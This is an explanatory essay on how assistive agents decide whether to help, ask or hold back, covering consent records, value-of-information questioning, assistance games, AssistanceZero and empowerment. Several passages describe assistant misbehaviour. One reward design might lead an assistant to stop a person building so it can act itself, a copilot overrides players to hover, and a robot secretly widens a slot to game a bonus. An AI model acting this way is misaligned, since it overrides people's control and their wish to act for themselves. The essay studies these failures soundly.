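Some people would reject the rule even if its utilities and probabilities were exactly right. In Horvitz's formula, unwanted help lowers the expected utility of acting, but a large enough benefit can always outweigh this. Suppose the person at the bookshelf has said, "Leave it, I'm fine." A helper following the rule will lower p, perhaps to 0.05. But if the person then swears, sighs and looks round the room four times, the helper may raise p above the threshold again and take the panel. The person meant the refusal as a decision about their own shelf, but the helper used it only as evidence for estimating p.

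Tang and colleagues deal with this by keeping permission out of the utility calculation. Their model keeps a separate record of what the user has allowed, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, a change to its terms or a withdrawal can alter that record. The assistant may guess from someone's behaviour that they would probably give permission, but it can't treat that guess as permission. Before comparing utilities, it removes every action the user hasn't authorized, so it can't choose an unauthorized action however large the benefit.

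Strictly requiring verified consent would rule out a lot of welcome help, such as a friend passing a screwdriver to someone whose hands are full. Stopping to get consent in that case would be annoying. People can partly solve this by giving general permission in advance, such as "Hold the frame whenever it wobbles, but don't touch the panels." This works better for a household robot than for a passing stranger, who has no record of such permission.

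A reasonable compromise is to let a clear refusal rule out the refused action, and to weigh probabilities and utilities when the person hasn't said whether they want help. If someone building shelves refuses help with a panel, the helper can then ignore swearing and sighing as reasons to take it. The refusal shouldn't cover emergencies the person wasn't thinking about, and it may expire. "Not now" leaves room for a later offer, and "I want to do this one myself" probably doesn't apply to the second shelf.

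## Asking before helping

The helper should choose between an offer ("Want a hand with that?") and a clarifying question ("Are you putting that in, or checking which way it goes?") based on what the helper doesn't know.

If the person has called, "Give me a hand, would you?", there is no point in offering help, because the helper already knows it is wanted. The helper may still need to ask a clarifying question to find out whether to steady the frame, look for a missing screw or push from the other side. When the person has said nothing, the helper usually knows what would help, such as putting the panel in the top slot, but not whether help would be welcome.

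### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much a helper can expect an answer to improve their choice. To calculate it, the helper works out the best choice after each possible answer and averages the utilities of those choices, weighted by how likely each answer is. The helper then subtracts the utility of the best choice without asking.

After the person at the bookshelf had looked round the room once, the probability that they wanted help was 0.62. With the utilities used earlier, a helper who can't ask should act, which gives an expected utility of 0.62. The table shows how much three questions would add if the person answers honestly.

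| Question | Best choice after each answer | Expected utility before costs | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Want a hand with that?" | Yes: act. No: hold back | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| "Are you putting that in, or checking which way it goes?" | Putting it in: act. Checking: hold back | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| "Is this shelf for novels or cookbooks?" | Act either way | 0.62 | 0 |

The clarifying question is worth much less than the offer because someone who is putting the panel in may still want to do it alone. Learning that they are putting it in raises the probability that they want help only from 0.62 to 0.69.

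The earlier utilities for asking imply that a question also lowers utility, by 0.15 for someone who wants help and 0.30 for someone who doesn't, or about 0.21 on average here. Subtracting this leaves the offer with an expected utility of 0.79, still well above the 0.62 from acting. If the clarifying question is just as disruptive, its expected utility is 0.50, so the helper would do better to act without asking it.

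Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this kind of calculation into an assistant called REVOIR, which they describe in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. It deals with ambiguous requests, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" (there are several versions of the film). REVOIR uses a large language model for each step:

1. It lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores serve as rough probabilities.
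2. It writes some possible questions. For each one, it simulates how a user with each of those meanings would reply.
3. It updates the probabilities after each simulated reply, drafts the response it would then give, and estimates how well that response would suit the user.
4. It averages these estimates and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing an answer. If the result is higher than the value of responding immediately, it asks the question.

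### Answers that change nothing

A common alternative is to keep asking until the assistant is sure enough of what the user wants, but an assistant can become much surer without making a better choice. A question with two equally likely answers provides one bit of information. If the shelf is equally likely to be for novels or cookbooks, asking which therefore provides one bit, while the offer provides about 0.96. An assistant that picked the most informative question would ask about the books and learn nothing about whether to touch the panel.

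Asking is useful only if some possible answer would change what the helper does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate a well-known proof that free information can't make the best choice worse on average, since the helper can always stick to the original plan. The proof assumes that asking changes nothing except what the helper knows. That assumption fails if, for example, someone carrying a panel turns round to answer and drops it.

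The researchers compared REVOIR with a version they built to seek certainty about the user's meaning instead of a good response. They tested both on ambiguous factual questions, using a small language model and a generous length limit for questions and answers. The version seeking certainty asked 9.1 questions per conversation, compared with 5.6 for REVOIR, but its answers were no better, scoring 0.54 out of 1 compared with 0.55.

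### Results with simulated users

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. It had to prepare meals for users whose preferences it didn't know, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59 percent of the preferences of users in the examples and 56 percent of those of new users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52 percent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions.

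REVOIR asked fewer questions, but the comparison slightly favors it because the other assistants weren't designed to account for the burden of asking. However, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the others could ask as they went along.

The researchers found that GPT-5.4-mini asked less on the factual questions when it reasoned for longer. At any setting above low reasoning effort, it asked very little, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers think models that reason for longer use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

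Given some time to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked nothing and still outscored every method that asked questions, because it tended to cover several meanings in one answer. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four different productions, and the scoring didn't penalize long answers. A helper working on a bookshelf can't try several meanings at once, since the panel can only go in one way at a time.

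Language models played the users in all of these tests. People who read 89 of the conversations about factual questions agreed with the simulated user in 72 of them about whether the final answer was satisfactory. REVOIR still performed well in a test where the simulated users brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess."

A bigger limitation for unsolicited help is that the user always spoke first. Someone who asks who played Santa wants to be told, so the question of whether help is welcome never comes up, and REVOIR chooses only between asking and acting. To adapt it for the bookshelf, a designer would need to add holding back as a choice and "wants to be left alone" as a possible intention.

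The designer would also need a different way to measure how much a question burdens the person. In the main tests with factual questions, REVOIR applied no penalty to questions of up to 100 words or answers of up to 50, but even a question as short as "Want a hand?" can break someone's concentration.

### Acting first and accepting correction

Sometimes the easiest way to find out what a person wants is to do something and see whether they object. Suppose the person at the bookshelf has asked for help, and the helper is 80 percent sure they want the left side of the frame held. Asking would take five seconds. Holding the wrong side and being corrected would waste ten seconds, but this would happen only one time in five, so guessing wastes two seconds on average. The helper should therefore hold the left side without asking.

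If a wrong guess could split the wood and waste an hour, acting first would cost 12 minutes on average, and the helper should ask. Provided that a correction is as informative as an answer, acting first is better when:

Probability of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake and its correction < cost of asking

REVOIR accounts for this by including the benefit of trying again after a correction in the value of acting. With the small language model and a generous word allowance, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when users couldn't correct it. When they could, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. With the tightest allowance, questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the total to 2.2. A program that asked until it was sure went from 3.9 questions to 9.9 and still needed two corrections.

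Helping before asking works only if the help can be undone. A helper who fits a panel for someone can take it out again, unless it is glued, but the person has still lost the chance to find the right angle alone.

The person must also be able to object, which means noticing the mistake in time and feeling free to point it out. Simulated users readily correct a response that misses the point because politeness doesn't hold them back. But a guest whose host takes a panel out of their hands may just say thank you, and someone building their first bookshelf may not realize that a panel is backwards until they put books on it. A robot that took the lack of an objection for approval would misread both people.

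### Missing knowledge and varying preferences

An assistant can be unsure because it knows too little about someone, or because that person's preferences vary. More information would remove the first kind of uncertainty, called reducible or epistemic, but not the second, called irreducible or aleatoric. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose that assistants should distinguish the two before deciding whether to ask.

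For example, two apps might both put the probability that the person at the bookshelf wants help at 0.50. One has no record of this person building anything, while the other has a record of them accepting help with ten pieces of furniture and refusing it with ten. A simple estimate is the share of yeses in the record after adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no. If the person now says yes, the inexperienced app should raise its estimate for next time from 0.50 to 0.67, but the experienced one only to 0.52. Asking therefore gives the experienced app almost no information about what the person generally wants.

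An and colleagues suggest matching the question to the gap in the assistant's knowledge. An assistant relying on what other people tend to like could ask whether this user usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches the desk. If it already knows the user's preference but isn't sure about the present situation, it could ask, "Are you working on the screen right now?" If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the assistant should wait for another reading. When a preference really varies, the assistant could choose the action that is easiest to reverse, and ask only if the consequences are substantial.

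The paper is a proposal with no experiment behind it, and the last piece of advice suits some people better than others. Someone who doesn't mind either way loses nothing if the app guesses. But someone who accepts help half the time may have good reasons the app can't see, such as guests arriving at six. Watching them for another year might not make their choices easier to predict, even though they know what they want today. The app should stop asking what they usually want, but offering help can still be worthwhile.

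### Waiting to be asked

A helper could avoid most of these calculations by waiting for a request. A request shows that the person wants help, and usually what they want help with, and waiting for it doesn't interrupt them. This works well between friends who ask each other for things all the time, but badly when people who want help don't ask for it.

In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) had 20 people each build a 32-piece 3D puzzle, with a robot arm to fetch some of the pieces. The researchers hid the 23rd piece in a cardboard box on the table. Participants who got stuck could say "need help" to speak to a person outside the room, who couldn't see them.

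Participants took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realizing they needed it, in a task that lasted about 26 minutes. Four took more than three minutes, and two never asked. In interviews, 13 of the 20 mentioned fear of bothering others, and seven mentioned fear of being judged. Two people couldn't complete the puzzle, and another two finished it without the missing piece.

Some of the delay may have been sensible. The researchers judged from video when participants had realized they needed help, and participants spent part of the time after that checking the instructions and trying to solve the problem themselves. But 70 percent also showed clear signs of frustration and stress, such as touching their faces or even panting, so they may not have been enjoying the challenge.

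Most participants expected asking a robot for help to be easier than asking a human. If a human was helping, 14 preferred to ask and six preferred to get help without asking. For a robot, 11 liked the idea of asking and 11 liked the idea of unsolicited help. No robot helped them with the missing piece, so their answers about robots are predictions.

Helpers tend to underestimate how reluctant people are to ask for help. Bohns and Flynn (2010), in *Why Didn't You Just Ask?*, surveyed teaching assistants and volunteer peer advisers at the start and end of a semester. On average, the advisers expected 12.6 students to ask them for help, and 7.6 did. The teaching assistants expected 17.8, and 14.7 did. In a second study, 232 people read about situations in which someone needed help. Those who imagined being the helper thought a request was more likely and less embarrassing than those who imagined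 needing help did.

A helper who makes this mistake expects people to ask, and so reads too much into silence. Suppose the helper starts with a probability of 0.50 that the person at the bookshelf wants help, and two minutes pass without a request. If 80 percent of people who want help would have asked by then, and people who don't want help never ask, the probability falls to 0.17. If only 30 percent would have asked, it falls to 0.41. With the thresholds from the earlier example, the helper should hold back at 0.17 but offer help at 0.41.

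Waiting to be asked may be worst for the people who need help most. *The care receivers perspective* notes that people find it hard to ask for help even when they desperately need it, and that those who can't return a favour often feel ashamed or guilty. Customs also affect whether people ask. According to *Will This Help Be Helpful?*, people in Japan often hesitate to say what they need out of consideration for others, who are expected to work it out. That is harder for strangers because they have little shared context.

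### How much of a burden a request is

People who hesitate to ask for help often overestimate how much they would bother others. Zhao and Epley tested this with 50 pairs of strangers in a botanical garden (*Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, 2022). One person in each pair could have a free instant photo if they asked the other to take it. Before asking, they predicted the stranger's reaction on scales from 0 to 10. Afterwards, the stranger privately filled in a similar survey using the same scales.

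| | Asker's prediction | Helper's report |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to help | 7.45 | 8.87 |
| Inconvenience | 3.21 | 0.51 |
| Discomfort of refusing | 6.74 | 4.78 |

The first stranger agreed in all but four cases. In another experiment in the same garden, people underestimated how willing even their friends and partners would be.

Researchers disagree about why people say yes so readily. An earlier series of studies, *If you need help, just ask* (2008), found that people underestimated by as much as 50 percent the chance that others would agree to a request. It attributed this to askers not appreciating how awkward it is to refuse. Zhao and Epley argue that askers mostly fail to appreciate how much others want to help. In the first garden experiment, 74 percent of askers thought social pressure would play some part in the stranger's decision, but only 2 percent of the strangers said it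 had.

The disagreement matters because if people agree only to avoid the embarrassment of refusing, a request is more of a burden than their answer suggests. The garden results are good evidence against this for small favours, but weaker evidence for larger ones, such as an evening of furniture assembly. *A helping hand is hard at work* (Newark, Bohns and Flynn, 2017) reports that people also underestimate how much effort others will put into helping them, and attributes this to overlooking the guilt a helper would feel about doing too little. So pressure may still affect how hard people work at a favour they were happy to agree to.

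### Whether an offer makes it easier

An offer spares the person from having to ask, which people seem to find harder than offering. Medical Xpress' *A Sentiment for All Seasons* (2008) reports a study in which people were much more likely to offer a casual friend help, such as a ride to the station, than to ask for it. The gap was smaller between closer friends. Because of the photo experiments, Zhao now offers to take strangers' pictures without waiting for them to ask, according to Chicago Booth.

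Accepting an offer may also leave people feeling less indebted than asking for help. In *Importance of Locus of Help Initiation and Type of Outcome* (Greenberg and Saxe, 1975), 149 students imagined borrowing a library book from a classmate. Those who imagined asking for the book felt more obliged to return the favour than those who imagined being offered it, but they liked the classmate more.

An earlier experiment by Broll and colleagues found the opposite about liking. Among participants working on a difficult logic problem, those who had to ask a consultant for help liked the consultant less than those who were offered it. Greenberg and Saxe suggest that asking the consultant meant admitting to being less capable, whereas the classmate just happened to have the book. Fitting a panel is closer to the logic problem, so an offer probably protects the person's pride more than it would in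 a library.

An offer of help can create pressure to accept it, and it can also be unpleasant in itself. *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness* describes an experiment in which participants were less likely to reject help when it cost the other person more. They may have felt that refusing a generous offer would be rude, or they may have valued it more. In research described by PsyPost, people who were offered unwanted help tended to feel less competent and less in control.

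Embarrassment and politeness also make the answer less reliable. Suppose one in five people who want help say no out of embarrassment, and one in ten who don't want it say yes out of politeness. In the bookshelf example, holding back after a mistaken no still scores 0.3, so expected utility before subtracting the penalty for asking falls from 1.00 to about 0.88, and the value of the offer falls from 0.38 to about 0.26. After subtracting the penalty, asking is only slightly better than acting straight away. The helper should still respect a no, but has a good reason to make both answers easy to give.

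The wording of an offer may help. Bohns and Flynn had students read a memo inviting new employees to use a mentoring scheme. Students who imagined being new employees thought the memo would work better if it acknowledged that asking can feel awkward than if it described the practical benefits. Those who imagined being mentors showed no reliable preference. For someone struggling with a bookshelf, "These things are a nightmare. Shout if you want another pair of hands" is probably better than "I could do that much faster." The first offer also doesn't need an answer.

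A robot can show that it is available to help without speaking. Several people who built the puzzle in San Martin and colleagues' study suggested that the robot change colour when it was ready to assist. Three wanted it to keep working while it helped them, so that they wouldn't feel they were disturbing it.

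## Assistance games and help over many steps

Putting up a bookshelf takes dozens of steps, and a helper who watches the first few can give better help with the rest. The rule for acting, asking or holding back covers only one decision at a time. It doesn't account for what the helper will know later, or for how a mistake now may interfere with the next ten steps.

### A goal the assistant can't see

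Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, model help over many steps as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a series of choices in which each action changes the situation and earns a reward. The hidden-goal version has these parts:

- a set of states, such as which panels are in place
- a set of possible goals, one of which the person has from start to finish
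- the person's actions and the assistant's actions, which normally include the no-op (doing nothing for one step)
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another
- a reward for each action, which depends on the state and the goal and always measures what is good for the person
- the person's policy, meaning how likely they are to take each action in each state if they have a given goal
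- starting probabilities for the states and goals

The person and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees the state and everything the person does, but never the goal. It tries to maximize the expected total reward. Its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far, because something the person did ten steps ago may still be evidence of what they want.

The no-op is more useful here than in a single decision because the person makes another move while the assistant does nothing, and that move may reveal the person's goal. Fern and colleagues point out that people's first few actions often reveal it, so an assistant usually doesn't need to plan how to gather information. Their assistant updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule after every action the person takes. It then estimates the value of each action it could take, including the no-op, by looking only a step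 or so ahead. In two simple computer games, this saved human players a lot of work. Looking further ahead improved the results slightly but took much more computing. The experiments included no questions like REVOIR's, though the model could include them as another kind of action.

### When the person knows the assistant is learning

In the hidden-goal model, the person is part of the surroundings. They have fixed habits and never change what they do to help the assistant understand them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the person a second player. Their model is now usually called an assistance game. At each step, the person and the assistant both choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward:

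R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ (theta) is what the human wants. Only the human knows θ at the start. Because both players get the same reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

Teaching a robot can require a person to do a task less efficiently than they would alone. Someone who makes coffee as fast as possible teaches a watching robot less than someone who stops to show it where the spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is not, in general, the person's best choice. In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to this person and a staple 0.48. Alone, they would make two paperclips,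 worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that they prefer paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their own work is worth 1.00, which is 0.04 less. But the robot then concludes that they like both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

To find the best policy, the assistant would need a plan for every way events could unfold. If the person and the assistant each choose from five actions every round, ten rounds can go about 95 trillion ways. The assistant can summarize the past as probabilities for the person's possible goals, but it still has to plan for all the ways those probabilities might change.

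Fern and colleagues prove that hidden-goal problems are PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. They are therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and few people expect to find a method that solves them all quickly. The proof relies on strange cases in which the person's actions reveal nothing useful until it is too late, so everyday problems may be easier.

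Assistance games are also hard to solve because a solution has to specify what the person should do as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a single imaginary coordinator could plan for both players by telling the assistant what to do and giving the person a separate instruction for each θ they might have. With five actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator would have to choose at every step from nearly ten million sets of instructions for the person alone, and this number grows exponentially with the number of possible values. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows θ. That made larger problems solvable, and in the solutions the simulated person did teach the robot.

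### Guessing the next step

Fern and colleagues also describe a restricted model in which simple guessing works well. The assistant has a "helper action" to match each thing the person might do next. Suppose someone is carrying a finished bookshelf through a building, and a robot can open one door ahead of them at each fork. If the robot opens the left door and the person goes left, the help is worth 1. If the person goes right, they open that door themselves and are no worse off than without the robot.

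The assistant uses a policy that never plans ahead:

1. It keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done.
2. For each possible next action, it adds up the starting probabilities of the listed goals for which the person would accept that action.
3. It helps with the action that has the highest total.

Fern and colleagues prove that the average number of wrong guesses is never more than the entropy of the starting probabilities. Entropy measures how uncertain the assistant is at the start, and equals the average of log₂(1 ÷ probability) across the goals, weighted by each goal's probability. Eight equally likely goals have an entropy of 3 bits, and a thousand have just under 10. So a robot with a thousand possible destinations would guess wrong fewer than ten times on average, however long the journey.

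The proof depends on each wrong guess removing at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the robot opens the left door and the person goes right. Anyone willing to go left would have used the open door, so the robot can rule out every goal for which left was acceptable. If those goals had at least half of the probability, at most half is left. If they had less than half, the goals for which right was acceptable also had less than half, because otherwise the robot would have opened the right door. Only those goals can remain, so less than half of the probability is left.

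After n wrong guesses, the goals on the list therefore have a total starting probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal is always on the list, so its starting probability can't be higher than that. A goal with a starting probability of 1/8 allows at most three wrong guesses, and one with 1/2 allows only one. Averaging this limit over all the goals gives the entropy. The limit depends on the assistant's starting probabilities even when they are wrong, so a robot that gave the true destination a probability of only 1/64 could guess wrong as many as six times.

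This is an impressive result for such a simple policy, but it relies on assumptions that fit a struggling person poorly. The person must be competent without help. If they keep trying a panel in the wrong slot, the assistant will rule out the right one, and the proof fails once the true goal is ruled out. The person must also accept any help that suits their goal. If they take a longer route to avoid an intrusive robot, the robot will rule out the room they are heading for.

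The remaining assumption is that wrong help does no harm. The restricted model leaves out the option of doing nothing (a no-op), because an assistant that can't do harm never has a reason to hold back.

### When wrong guesses have a cost

Suppose the building has eight rooms, all equally likely, and the person reaches one of them through three forks. Fern and colleagues use this kind of branching tree to show that some problems have no good policy. Left and right are equally likely at each fork, whatever the person did before, so any robot will guess wrong half of the time, or an average of 1.5 times over three forks.

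Now suppose that each rejected guess costs c, perhaps because the open door blocks the corridor and the person has to put the bookshelf down to close it. An accepted guess still gains 1. The three forks are then worth:

1.5 × 1 − 1.5 × c = 1.5(1 − c)

Guessing is worth 0.75 if c is 0.5 and −1.5 if c is 2, while a robot that only watches gets 0. Watching is better once c is more than 1. The one-decision rule gives the same answer, since its threshold, c ÷ (c + 1), is above 0.5 when c is above 1.

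Watching also prepares the robot to help later. Suppose there are four more doors between the last fork and the room. A robot that watched the person take all three forks can open those four doors without a mistake and gain 4. A robot that guessed from the start also gains 4 from those doors, but its total includes whatever it gained or lost at the forks. When c is 3, the guessing robot loses 3 at the forks and ends up with 1.

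The entropy bound still limits the number of mistakes, but not how much damage they do. Studies of unwanted help suggest that c is seldom zero. In the bookshelf example it could easily be more than 1, because screwing the wrong panel in tightly wastes more time than screwing in the right one saves.

An assistant can reduce c by giving advice that the person is free to ignore. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, propose an assistant that makes suggestions of the form "have you considered doing this?" It assumes that the person picks an action, compares it with the suggestion, and is more likely to switch the better the suggestion looks to them. In one version of their formula, people follow advice 88 percent of the time when it looks two points better than their own choice, and 12 percent of the time when it looks two points worse.

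Good advice can look bad to someone who has misread the diagram. In earlier models, the assistant knew about such errors in advance, while De Peuter and Kaski's assistant tries to infer them along with the person's goal. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, it did better than assistants that learned what the user wanted and then took over. A version that could also act on its own did better still, but left the user with less control. Even advice, though, takes a lot away from someone who wants to work out the panel alone.

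### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house from blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions, including doing nothing. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point and doing it incorrectly loses 1, whether the person or the assistant does it.

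The researchers first tried PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to higher rewards. They used it to train an assistant with a simulated person. When building alone, the simulated person completed 71 percent of a house using 200 block actions. With the trained assistant, the simulated person completed 72 percent using 203 actions, and the assistant contributed 0 percent.

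PPO had learned to do almost nothing because doing nothing loses no points, while an assistant that can't yet recognize houses loses points by putting nearly every block in the wrong place. It could earn points by working out the plan first, but it had to learn to predict and act at the same time, from a single score that also depended on the person's moves. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and giving it extra encouragement to place correct ones, which raised its contribution to 7 percent. They warn that rewarding only its own actions could be dangerous, since an assistant might then stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

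AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network learns to predict which block belongs in each position, and another learns to predict the person's next move. Because the researchers know the plan during training, the network can learn from its wrong predictions even when the assistant does nothing. The program then uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of moves and learns to choose the most promising one. It built 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. A version without memory of earlier moves didn't help, presumably because the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person has done.

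The simulated person also had to make realistic mistakes. Models trained to build as efficiently as possible finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. Assistants trained with these efficient builders did worst when paired with other simulated people. The researchers therefore used a model that combined some planning with imitation of five real players.

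In the final test, 16 people each built a house alone and with three different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for a program trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to correction. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest of them.

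This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce an assistant that real people find useful. But mistakes do little harm in Minecraft. A wrong block loses one point and takes one action to remove, so c is about 1 and placing a block is worthwhile whenever the assistant is more than half sure it is right. The participants had also agreed to build an assigned house with an assistant, so the experiment couldn't test whether the assistant would leave people alone when they didn't want help.

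### Acting so as to be understood

AssistanceZero learned with a simulated person who wasn't trying to teach it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) ask what an assistant could gain by assuming that people choose their actions partly to reveal their goals. Full assistance games are still too slow to solve while a person waits, even with the shortcut by Malik and colleagues, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for cases that a single action can resolve.

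In their example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. Plan A needs both new blocks at the side. Plan B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives plan A a starting probability of 0.2, and the person puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes the person acts as if alone. Someone with plan A would always choose the side, and someone with plan B would choose it half of the time, so the probability of plan A rises only to 0.33. Plan B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top, which spoils plan A. Whenever the starting probability of plan A is below one third, the person cannot prevent this.

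A "pragmatic" robot assumes that the person has thought about how the robot will interpret the move. Someone with plan B could have put the block on top, which was just as good for plan B and would have ruled out plan A. Since the person didn't, the robot is certain after one move that they want plan A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal can be signaled this way without making the plan worse, one round of such reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy. They calculated the block example but didn't test it with people.

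Most of the time, a struggling person probably doesn't choose actions to inform a robot. They may not know that anyone is watching, and someone on a third try with a panel has little attention to spare for how a robot will interpret it. They also can't choose the most informative of several good moves if they haven't found one.

Reading signals into ordinary fumbling can make an assistant badly overconfident. If the person in the block example is concentrating only on the task, the probability of plan A after they choose a side block is 0.33. The pragmatic robot is certain of plan A, so it will be wrong about two times out of three. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism that pragmatic robots depend heavily on whether people intend to teach. They reply that such robots respond more to what people do, which gives people more control. This is a good argument for users who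 have learned how the robot interprets their actions, but the added control won't help someone who has never thought about it.

Some struggling people do send signals, such as holding up the panel, sighing in someone's direction, or looking from the shelf to the helper and back, as the man did when toddlers failed to notice his marker. An assistant should treat these signals as messages and interpret the person's other behavior literally.

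### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant could try to increase what a person's own actions can achieve, without inferring their goals at all. Researchers call this capacity empowerment. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the number of different situations a person could bring about within a certain time. Someone who can reach four different situations has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant moves a box out of the way so that they can reach eight, they have 3 bits, and the assistant doesn't need to know which of the eight they want.

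Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this with goal inference in a simulated grid. Heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, who wanted to reach a particular square, and only the assistant could move the blocks. These are the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre:

| Assistant's method | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infer which of two squares is the goal, when one of them is | 100% | 2.6 |
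| Infer which of two squares is the goal, when neither is | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infer the goal from all possible squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increase empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when it had a short, correct list of goals, but without one it failed about half of the time. In the failures, the assistant moved a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then stood waiting beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed there. One wrong guess kept the person from reaching the goal at all, the opposite of what the helper-action model assumes. An assistant that increased empowerment would have moved the block simply because it was in the way.

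Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft with help from a computer copilot that couldn't see the landing site. With a copilot trained only to land successfully, people succeeded 17 percent of the time. Adding a small reward for a rough measure of empowerment raised this to 33 percent, because the copilot learned to keep the craft steady. When the reward was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft has more options in the air than on the ground.

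The hovering copilot illustrates a general problem. Reaching a goal often means giving up alternatives. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. Similarly, loose planks could still become a bench or a table instead of a bookshelf, so an assistant that aimed only at empowerment might favor leaving the bookshelf unfinished.

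The same paper partly deals with this by measuring "effective" empowerment, which is how much the person's actual behavior influences the future, rather than everything they could do in theory. It proves that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward, but only if people's goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes and the assistant looks far enough ahead. Someone who buys a flat-pack bookshelf doesn't have goals spread that evenly. In a simulation with no human participants, set in a cramped kitchen, an assistant using the method scored 91, one that moved at random scored 69, and one that inferred the cook's rewards scored 39.

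Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to grids like these and trained the assistant to empower only its user. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and what it was trained to increase. A robot that clears space for someone building a bookshelf might stack the boxes against a flatmate's door.

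Empowerment works best as a guide when the assistant has very little idea what the person wants. Clearing the floor or putting the right screwdriver within reach is useful for almost any goal, and it lets the person handle the panel themselves. When the goal is obvious, the assistant can help faster by inferring it. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, and an assistant could switch from empowerment to inference as it becomes surer of the goal.

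### Wanting to do it oneself

Rewarding an assistant for empowerment, or what a person's own actions can achieve, doesn't necessarily protect people who want to do things alone. If a robot will build any shelf the person points at, the person is highly empowered because pointing greatly influences the future, but they still haven't built a shelf themselves.

Critics of assistance games similarly worry that if the person and the assistant share a reward for a finished shelf, the assistant has an incentive to finish it itself. In the Minecraft game, a correct block earns a point no matter who places it. An assistant with that reward can't learn that someone wants to build alone, even if they repeatedly push it away, because none of the goals it considers includes that wish.

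Defenders of assistance games can point out that the mathematics allows a robot to hold back. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on what each party does, so it can be higher when the person fits the panel than when the robot does. Suppose a fitted panel is worth 1, with a bonus of v if the person fits it alone, and they have an 80 percent chance of managing. Helping is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0.8 × (1 + v), so the robot should hold back if v is more than 0.25. If it doesn't know whether v is 0 or 1, it should hold back when the probability that v is 1 is more than 25 percent.

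A bonus for the person's own actions may still reward the wrong thing. A robot could quietly widen the slot while the person looks for a screwdriver. The panel would slide in on the next try, and the person would earn the full bonus, even though they wanted to solve the problem themselves. To represent that preference, the state would have to record what the robot did to the slot and what the person had worked out. A designer could include both, but would have to anticipate the need for them.

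The models also keep θ fixed throughout, but a person's wish to work alone can change. Someone may be happy to work alone for four tries and desperate for help after the fifth. A designer could define one value of θ as "wants to work alone for the first 20 minutes", although the person may not know in advance how long their patience will last.

A big enough gain from helping could outweigh any value of v, so the assistant should still rule out anything the person has clearly refused before it compares rewards.

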